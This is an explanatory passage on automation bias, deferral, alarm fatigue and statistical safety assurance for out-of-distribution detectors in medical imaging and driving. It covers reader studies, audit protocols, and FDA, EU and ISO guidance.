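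### Automation bias in image reading

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions, even when other evidence contradicts them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

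| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from right suggestions helping. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the figures don't apply directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

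Experience protected readers more in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 scans unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable either way.

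A cancer that the software fails to mark is more like a missed OOD image, because the reader gets no warning. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed and 14 cases without cancer in which it marked something.

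The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the system missed. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the system hadn't highlighted the right area.

The 32-point fall is more than twice the 14 points that would cancel the detector's benefit in the worked example, but it may overstate the effect of the missing marks. On cases with false marks, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers called fewer cases suspicious in both groups. The round without AI always came first, and the readers may have become less willing to call a case suspicious by the second round.

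Hall also quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced readers used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. An update to the machine can cause an acquisition shift, which an OOD detector may also miss.

### An "accepted" mark or no mark

Software can put a mark on every image or only on those it flags. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) compared similar designs in four experiments with 152 participants who weren't medical experts. Each participant searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a digitally added cancer. A message correctly indicated 20 of these cancers and missed the other ten.

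In two of the experiments, a message appeared only when it indicated a cancer. In the other two, the remaining images also carried a message, such as "Cancer Absent". The researchers measured over-reliance by how many more cancers people missed when the message failed to indicate them. Over-reliance was greater when every image carried a message. People missed the fewest cancers overall when images with suspected cancers carried the message "Cancer Present" and the rest carried none.

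This suggests that an OOD detector should show a mark only on the images it flags, but the evidence is indirect because a "Cancer Absent" message is about whether the image shows cancer, while an "accepted" mark means only that the image resembles the detector's training data. None of the experiments had a condition without any messages, so they don't show whether people do worse with an aid that shows no message than with no aid. In one experiment, people missed more cancers when "Cancer Likely" appeared than when it didn't, and Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain why.

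A reassuring output can also make a reader more certain without prompting them to look at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who changed their confidence but not their rating after seeing an AI system's output. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

One possible remedy is to have people examine the image before they see the software's output. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who did this missed fewer cancers overall than when the software's marks were visible from the start, with no increase in false alarms. However, they missed 11% of correctly marked cancers instead of 6%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* also suggests that an unaided first reading may be safer. It describes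 a study of six breast radiologists in which the researchers secretly changed 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category.

AI support can raise readers' average accuracy and still increase their errors on cases the AI gets wrong, so automation bias doesn't mean that readers are better off without AI. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports a study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer. According to Technology Networks, 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with cancer.

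### When the system defers to a person

A system can withhold an uncertain answer and ask a person to decide, which researchers call *selective prediction* or deferral. They often estimate its benefit by combining stored answers from people and a model. This assumes that people judge a deferred case just as they would if no AI were involved.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, made such an estimate for photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Individual people were 96.1% accurate at judging whether an animal was present, and the model was 97.2% accurate. A system that deferred about 1% of the photographs to a person had a higher expected accuracy than either alone.

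The researchers then showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online. They chose the photographs so that the model was right about exactly half. Each person saw some photographs with no message, some with a notice that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the deferral notice alone. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy, with or without the notice.

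The closest match to a missed OOD image is a wrong prediction shown without a deferral notice. People were right only 41.9% of the time in that case, compared with an average of 50.6% for the same kind of photograph in the other three conditions. The notice seems to have protected people from the wrong prediction, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a missing notice, because people in the prediction-only condition may just have been following the prediction.

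People and the model also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. When people did not see the model's prediction, they were correct on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. A person's usual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of a model's errors they will catch. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies also note that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI reliably catch each other's errors.

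Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues found a less favourable result in medicine in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). They gave 259 US clinicians written cases, including chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). A patient could have any combination of the three.

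Each clinician first handled three cases without AI. In the next six, some clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the other clinicians, the software replaced wrong predictions with a message that the model was deferring to them. It also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers only the conditions for which the software identified a prediction to withhold.

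| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of needed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions whose predictions they could see.

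The increase in missed treatments was almost the same whether or not clinicians saw the predictions. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or another effect of the order may explain part of the increase. Overall accuracy was 62% without AI and 55% with predictions withheld, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Deferral worked better among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before. Their accuracy returned to its level without AI, and their rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians without such experience. Jabbour and colleagues hadn't designed the study to compare these groups, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

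The two experiments suggest that deferral works best when the system hides its prediction and the person takes the notice as a reason to look again. Bondi and colleagues asked a single yes-or-no question, so no other predictions could draw attention away from it. They don't expect their exact results to hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

Jabbour and colleagues' software also used the correct diagnoses, which no real detector has, to find and withhold every wrong prediction. In the 10,000-image example, the detector accepts 391 wrong predictions, and the radiologist would see them as ordinary predictions. That situation is closer to the second row of the table than to the third.

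### Showing uncertainty instead of a mark

Software could show how uncertain the model is and leave the decision to the reader. In an interview published by RSNA, the US radiology society, Dratsch suggests that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance (2024)* notes that earlier studies found mixed results from showing a model's confidence.

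Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested this on OOD images in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They asked 600 people online to label 16 photographs each, 12 of them heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. Participants saw either no predictions, the model's top prediction with its confidence, its top ten predictions with their confidences, or a conformal prediction set, which was larger when the model was less certain.

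The table gives the share of hard OOD photographs that people labelled correctly. "Hard" means that the model did badly on them.

| Hard OOD photographs | No prediction | Top prediction | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets (average 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets (average 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Across all the photographs, showing people the model's top prediction raised their accuracy from 41% to 63%. On the hard OOD photographs, people who saw the prediction were less accurate than people who didn't, even though the screen also showed the model's confidence.

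Prediction sets helped with the first group of hard photographs and made almost no difference with the second. On easy OOD photographs, they did worse than the top prediction (79.5% correct against 89.6%). A developer can't just use sets for hard images and single predictions for easy ones, because Zhang and colleagues used the correct labels to sort the photographs by difficulty. A list of 30 possible labels would also be awkward to use in a hospital.

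People may not become more cautious on their own when inputs are unfamiliar. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation (2022)* says that studies of people working with AI have rarely examined distribution shift. It cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on a model for out-of-distribution inputs, even though the model performed worse on them.

### Alarm fatigue

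Flags help only if people keep responding to them, and people tend to pay less attention to alarms after many false ones, which is called *alarm fatigue*. In the 10,000-image example, the classifier was right about 736 of the 875 flagged images, so 84% of the flags were false alarms. If 1% of images were OOD instead of 5%, that share would be 92%.

Woodland and colleagues warn that a detector with many false positives could cause alarm fatigue and distrust, but they didn't measure either. If the radiologist in the example dismissed half the flags without a proper look, only about 70 of the 530 errors would get extra attention.

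In Taib and colleagues' mammography study, median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks on the images and 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers often correctly dismissed false marks. To tell whether this was good judgment or fatigue, researchers would have to follow readers for longer and see whether they also began to dismiss correct marks.

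People don't always ignore marks that appear often. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, which used mammograms from 1996, an older system marked at least one area in 64% of cases. Readers were still more likely to recall a woman for further tests if the system had marked her images.

A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then accepts more errors. Suppose that in the 10,000-image example, a higher threshold flags 50% of OOD images and 1% of the rest. The number of flagged images falls from 875 to 345, and the share of them that the classifier got wrong rises from 16% to 23%. But accepted errors rise from 391 to 451, so 85% of the classifier's errors reach the radiologist without a warning.

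A detector that removes some of a classifier's errors could make a reader more likely to overlook the rest, if rarer errors are harder to notice. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, on a related effect in breast screening: the rarer a disease is, the more often readers miss it.

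## Assurance practice: auditing a score and arguing for safety

Before a hospital relies on an OOD score, an auditor can run the detector on labelled images and count how many OOD images it misses. But the hospital needs to know the miss rate on future images, and a test can only put an upper limit on that rate.

### What a test with no misses can show

Suppose a detector flags all 300 OOD images in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%. For $n$ images with no misses, it is

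$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 1% when $n = 300$. One miss would raise the limit to 1.6%, and three misses would raise it to 2.6%.

Now suppose the images come from ten scanners, 30 from each, and the detector flags either all the images from a scanner or none of them. The test then has only ten independent results, and the formula with $n = 10$ gives a limit of 26%. A detector that misses every image from one scanner in four would have about a 6% chance of passing.

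Real images usually fall between these two extremes. If $m$ images come from each scanner and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two images from the same scanner, the *effective sample size* is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation within a scanner | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
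| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

An auditor can't estimate the correlation from a test with no misses, because every image has the same result. Earlier tests in which the detector missed some images can help. Without them, the cautious choice is to use the last row.

More images from the same ten scanners don't help much. With a correlation of 0.1, collecting 3,000 images instead of 300 lowers the limit only from 3.8% to 3.0%. To get the cautious limit below 5%, the auditor would need 59 scanners with no misses, however many images each one supplied. Driving tests have the same problem, since a thousand frames from one foggy morning are weak evidence about fog on other days.

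Even a low limit applies only to the kind of OOD image tested. If all ten scanners came from two manufacturers, the test does not show how the score would perform on scanners from a third.

### How a total can hide a group

Suppose another test includes 1,900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The classifier misreads 76 images from the majority and 10 from the minority. The detector flags 90% of the majority's errors and 50% of the minority's, so overall it catches

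$$\frac{0.9 \times 76 + 0.5 \times 10}{86} \approx 85\%.$$

About 8 of the 1,900 majority patients (0.4%) get a wrong answer that the detector doesn't flag, compared with 5 of the 100 minority patients (5%). The overall share of errors caught barely depends on the minority. If the detector caught none of the ten wrong answers given to minority patients, it would still catch about 80% of all errors.

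Separate results would show the gap, but ten errors are too few to measure it well. If the detector catches five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from 19% to 81%. To measure the rate to within about ten percentage points, the auditor would need roughly 96 errors. At the minority's error rate of 10%, that requires about 960 minority patients instead of 100.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns about this kind of averaging in its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It adds that the risk is greater when different groups tend to attend different sites, because shortcut learning is then more likely.

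### Putting numbers into a safety argument

A safety argument has to combine test results with the conditions of use. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show how to do this in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, using a model that detects stop signs on public roads in Germany. The dangerous failure is to miss a stop sign. They want 99.99% confidence that the model misses at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning.

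If the car never leaves the conditions it was designed for, ordinary testing is enough. The model has to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 images of stop signs. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.2% would miss 200 on average but could miss fewer by chance, so the limit is set below 200.

But cars cross borders, and the design of signs can change. Let $q$ be the probability that an input is *out of scope*, meaning outside the intended conditions of use. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything out of scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the model always fails there. If $p$ is the upper limit on its failure rate within scope, then

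$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le p(1-q) + q.$$

They take $q$ to be 0.05%, based on data about where the cars drive and how often signs change. The tests then have to show that $p$ is at most 0.15%.

Checks during operation can relax this requirement. Suppose a monitor catches a share $d$ of the failures within scope, and another check catches a share $D$ of the out-of-scope inputs. The bound becomes

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le p(1-q)(1-d) + q(1-D).$$

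(Kläs and colleagues write the first term slightly differently, but the results are the same to the precision given here.)

In their example, the monitor catches 85 of 200 test failures (42.5%), but the lower confidence limit is about 30%, so they use $d = 0.30$. The other check uses GPS to detect when the car has left Germany. They assume that leaving Germany accounts for half of all out-of-scope cases and that the check works 99% of the time, which gives $D = 0.495$.

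| What the argument includes | Highest allowed value of $p$ | The same, if 0.1% of test labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Tests and out-of-scope inputs | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also the failure monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also the location check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The last column assumes that every wrong label hides a failure. If the developer relies on tests alone, the model would then have to miss fewer than 64 signs, rather than fewer than 149. Wrong labels on one image in a thousand offset the combined gain from the monitor and the location check, so an auditor should check a sample of the labels before trusting a very low failure rate.

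The weakest part of the argument is the estimate of $q$, which rests partly on expert judgement. If the true value were 0.3%, the model couldn't meet the target without a check for out-of-scope inputs, however well it did in tests. Kläs and colleagues therefore advise developers to use pessimistic estimates.

### Why an OOD score gets no number

This calculation includes a figure for the location check, but Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify one for more advanced out-of-scope detectors, such as those that compare an input with the training data. To estimate the share of out-of-scope inputs that a detector catches, the developer would need a representative sample of them, but has one only for inputs within scope. The developer can use that in-scope sample to measure how often the detector raises false alarms, and can compare detectors on particular collections of OOD images.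 Neither result gives the detection rate for the out-of-scope inputs that the system will meet in use.

The location check is different because its task is narrow. "Outside Germany" is clearly defined, and the developer can estimate from records how often cars leave the country and how often GPS fails.

Hospitals can run similar checks. Medical image files usually record the make of scanner and the part of the body, so software can compare these entries with a list of approved values. The entries are sometimes wrong, but an auditor can measure how often by checking a sample of files. Comparing entries wouldn't detect an unfamiliar disease in an image from an approved scanner.

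A hospital example shows how much the missing figure matters. Suppose 5% of images are out of scope, the tests show that the classifier fails on at most 0.5% of the others, and the target is at most 1% unsafe outputs. The in-scope images use up 0.475 percentage points of the target, which leaves 0.525 for the out-of-scope images. The detector would have to catch at least

$$D = 1 - \frac{0.00525}{0.05} = 89.5\%$$

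of them.

The hospital could measure the detection rate for shifts it knows about, such as three new makes of scanner. Suppose these make up 60% of the out-of-scope images. If the hospital counts the other 40% as undetected, even detecting every image from the new scanners gives $D = 0.6$, which is far too low.

The hospital could test the classifier on the new scanners instead of claiming a figure it can't support. If the classifier does well, the hospital could count those scanners as within scope. If out-of-scope images then fell to 2% of all images and the in-scope failure rate stayed at 0.5%, the detector would need to catch about 75% of the out-of-scope images. An approved-scanner check might remove some of the rest.

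Assuming that the model fails on every out-of-scope input is very pessimistic, since a classifier may read most images from a new scanner correctly. But justifying a lower failure rate requires the same missing sample, because the rate on one new scanner may not hold for the next.

Kläs and colleagues still recommend using advanced detectors as a last line of defence, to catch some unforeseen problems. Their wider safety argument has two branches. One shows that the system meets a numerical target, and the other shows that the developer has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An OOD score with an unknown detection rate can support the second branch, provided its false alarms don't create a larger risk.

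### OOD detection in a safety case

In their 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues look at how OOD detection can help throughout a system's development, starting with the specification. At this stage, engineers set the limits of intended use, such as the heaviest rain a car should drive in, and these limits determine which inputs should count as unfamiliar. Engineers should also decide then what the system will do when an input is flagged, because handing control to a person or a simpler program affects the design of the whole system.

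While collecting data, developers can use OOD methods to find gaps in the training set or images that don't belong there. But Hodge and colleagues describe a comparison of 20 detectors in which label errors clearly reduced detection performance, and many detectors couldn't distinguish misclassified familiar images from OOD ones.

During testing, a cluster of flagged images from ordinary conditions may show that the model has not learned part of its intended domain. The developers can then collect more data or narrow the intended use. Testers should be independent of the developers, who should not have access to the test set while they train the model.

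Once the system is in use, its monitors should record any evidence that the assumptions in the safety case no longer hold. For example, if the safety case assumes that 1% of a hospital's patients are children and the actual share is 8%, the hospital needs to review the safety case even if no single image looks unusual.

Hodge and colleagues found papers that treat "in-distribution" as if it meant "safe", and use a detector's accuracy to judge how safely a system will operate. They object that a detector can be right 99% of the time and still leave a serious hazard. They also point out that an OOD input can be harmless. In their example, a robot has learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but irrelevant to the task, so the robot should carry on as normal.

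The review also distinguishes detectors that are part of the model from separate ones that run alongside it. A built-in detector is efficient, but its performance is closely tied to the model's, which matters if a safety case treats the detector as a second line of defence. Suppose the classifier misreads 2% of images and the detector accepts 10% of OOD images. A developer can't multiply these figures to get a 0.2% rate of accepted errors, because they describe different sets of images and the classifier and detector may fail on the same ones. The developer needs to count accepted errors directly for the safety case.

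### An audit protocol

An audit starts with a written statement of the intended use. For the pneumonia classifier, this might be frontal X-rays of adults in emergency departments, taken on three named makes of scanner, with a radiologist available within an hour. The statement determines which images belong in the test and what the fallback is.

The hospital then sets a target for harm, such as "at most 0.5% of accepted images lead to a missed pneumonia", because a target of "AUROC above 0.95" wouldn't limit harm. Hodge and colleagues recommend replacing vague requirements such as "a robust OOD detector" with a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, which developers can measure. The safety case still has to connect those rates with harm to patients.

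The developer fixes the classifier, the score and the threshold before anyone runs them on the test data. Otherwise, a good result may only reflect the number of attempts. Suppose a developer tries 20 detectors, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on 300 OOD images. Each detector has a 5% chance of missing none. If their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 misses none. The developer also needs to record which images helped to set the threshold, since Dang and colleagues found that the choice of images affects how well the threshold works.

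The test images should come from hospitals and scanners that supplied no training or tuning data, to expose the shortcuts described earlier. The auditor should collect a separate set for each expected shift, such as children, poor exposure, a new scanner and an unlisted disease. It also helps to include a kind of shift the developer doesn't know about. This can show whether the detector works only on shifts its developer prepared for, although one unexpected shift can't represent all the others.

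For every set, the auditor counts the accepted errors, false alarms and flagged errors, and reports them by patient group, hospital and scanner. The hypothetical result below is for the 0.5% target and assumes that the images are independent.

| Hospital | Accepted images | Missed pneumonias | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.46% |
| B | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.75% |
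| C | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| All | 2,500 | 4 | 0.16% | 0.37% |

Only hospital A has enough evidence to meet the target by itself, although it is the only one with any missed pneumonias. The total also meets the target, but mostly because of A's images. The auditor should report that the results for B and C are inconclusive and collect more images at both hospitals.

Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one limit is too low. With ten independent groups and 95% limits, the chance is about 40%. Using 99.5% limits reduces it to about 5%, but raises the limit for 400 images without an error from 0.75% to 1.3%.

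The fallback needs its own test. Suppose the classifier makes 20 dangerous errors, the detector flags 12 of them, and the reviewing radiologists correct 9 of those 12. Eleven errors still reach patients, eight that the detector accepted and three that the radiologists did not correct. The auditor can send known errors through the real review process and record how many the radiologists correct and how long the review takes. If they correct all 50 errors in a test, the 95% upper limit on the review's failure rate is 5.8%.

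For a vehicle, the fallback test also has to include the detector's running time. An average of 20 milliseconds is not enough if the detector sometimes takes two seconds. Hodge and colleagues found very few papers that report running times, and even fewer that consider the longest possible time.

The auditor has to repeat the audit after any change that could affect its results. Most scores depend on the classifier's features, so retraining the classifier can change the scores even if the formula and threshold stay the same. Hodge and colleagues also report evidence that fine-tuning a large pre-trained model can make OOD detection less robust. Changes to the scanner's software, the image processing or the patients a hospital treats can also make a new audit necessary. The auditor can rerun a fixed set of old cases to detect changes quickly, but should add new cases, because developers may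 gradually tune the system to do well on the old ones.

### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, software that analyses medical images generally counts as a medical device. The law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that the software isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, which describes guidance from January 2026.

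The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices covers much of the audit protocol. The FDA recommends that manufacturers:

- describe any quality checks on input images and explain how they suit the intended use
- explain how they chose any thresholds
- set the criteria for success or failure before the study
- keep the test data hidden from the model's developers
- report results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, clinical site and imaging equipment, among other factors
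- state any differences between the version they tested and the version they release

It also says that a single site is generally not enough to show that data represent the intended patients, and suggests that at least three sites in different parts of the US may be appropriate. Three sites would be useful, but they would be very weak evidence about sites in general. If a detector works at all three, the earlier formula gives a 95% upper limit of 63% on the share of similar sites where it fails.

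The FDA asks for a reasonable number of patients in each group, but it doesn't expect enough for a statistically reliable result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that group. A device could therefore have acceptable overall results while the evidence for a small group remains as inconclusive as the evidence for hospital C.

The FDA says the main evidence for software that helps doctors interpret images is typically a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. Such a study can reveal some of the over-reliance described in the previous section. To evaluate an OOD detector, the study would also need to include OOD images that the detector accepts and the classifier misclassifies.

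The draft recommends that manufacturers monitor devices after sale for shifts in the input data, changes in patients or disease prevalence, and changes in performance. Whether a manufacturer has to submit a monitoring plan depends on the route to market:

| Route | Who uses it | Monitoring plan |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already on the market | Generally not required in the submission |
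| De Novo | New types of device with low or moderate risk | The FDA may require one for that type of device |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The FDA may make one a condition of approval |

None of these recommendations calls for an OOD score or sets a minimum detection rate. A manufacturer could describe an OOD detector as a quality check on the input, or use one in a monitoring plan, but would still have to show that the device works for its intended use.

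The draft isn't binding, and the FDA labels it "Not for implementation". The FDA had put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. It made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027 in a list published on 1 October 2026, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The recommendations could still change before the FDA issues the final version.

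The rules for updates are further along, since FDA published the final version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) in August 2025. Such a plan lets a manufacturer make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one, though other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If a plan covers retraining the classifier, it would make sense to include a new test of the OOD detector, with the pass mark set in advance.

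In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI. This consultation imposed no new requirements.

### Europe, road vehicles and aviation

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A developer might use an OOD detector to help meet the general robustness requirement, but a good benchmark result for the detector wouldn't by itself show that the whole system is robust.

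For road vehicles, ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera system can't cope with a scene its designers didn't anticipate. This is close to the problem of unfamiliar inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with the safety of AI in road vehicles. Kläs and colleagues mentioned it in 2022, when it was still in development, as a project that was considering assurance cases. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning.

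A developer can't infer from the scope of these documents that a particular OOD score is acceptable evidence. Their wording on monitoring can change between editions, so the safety case should cite the edition and clause it relies on. It should also explain why the detector's measured performance satisfies that clause under the intended conditions of use.

In 2025, Hodge and colleagues were still calling for a standard that would define how to verify and validate OOD detection in autonomous systems. They argue that in a safety-critical system, missing few OOD inputs matters more than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms would slow the system down and make operators distrust it. They also want measures that account for the task and situation, since a missed warning about a blocked lane, for example, is more serious at 110 km/h than in a car park.
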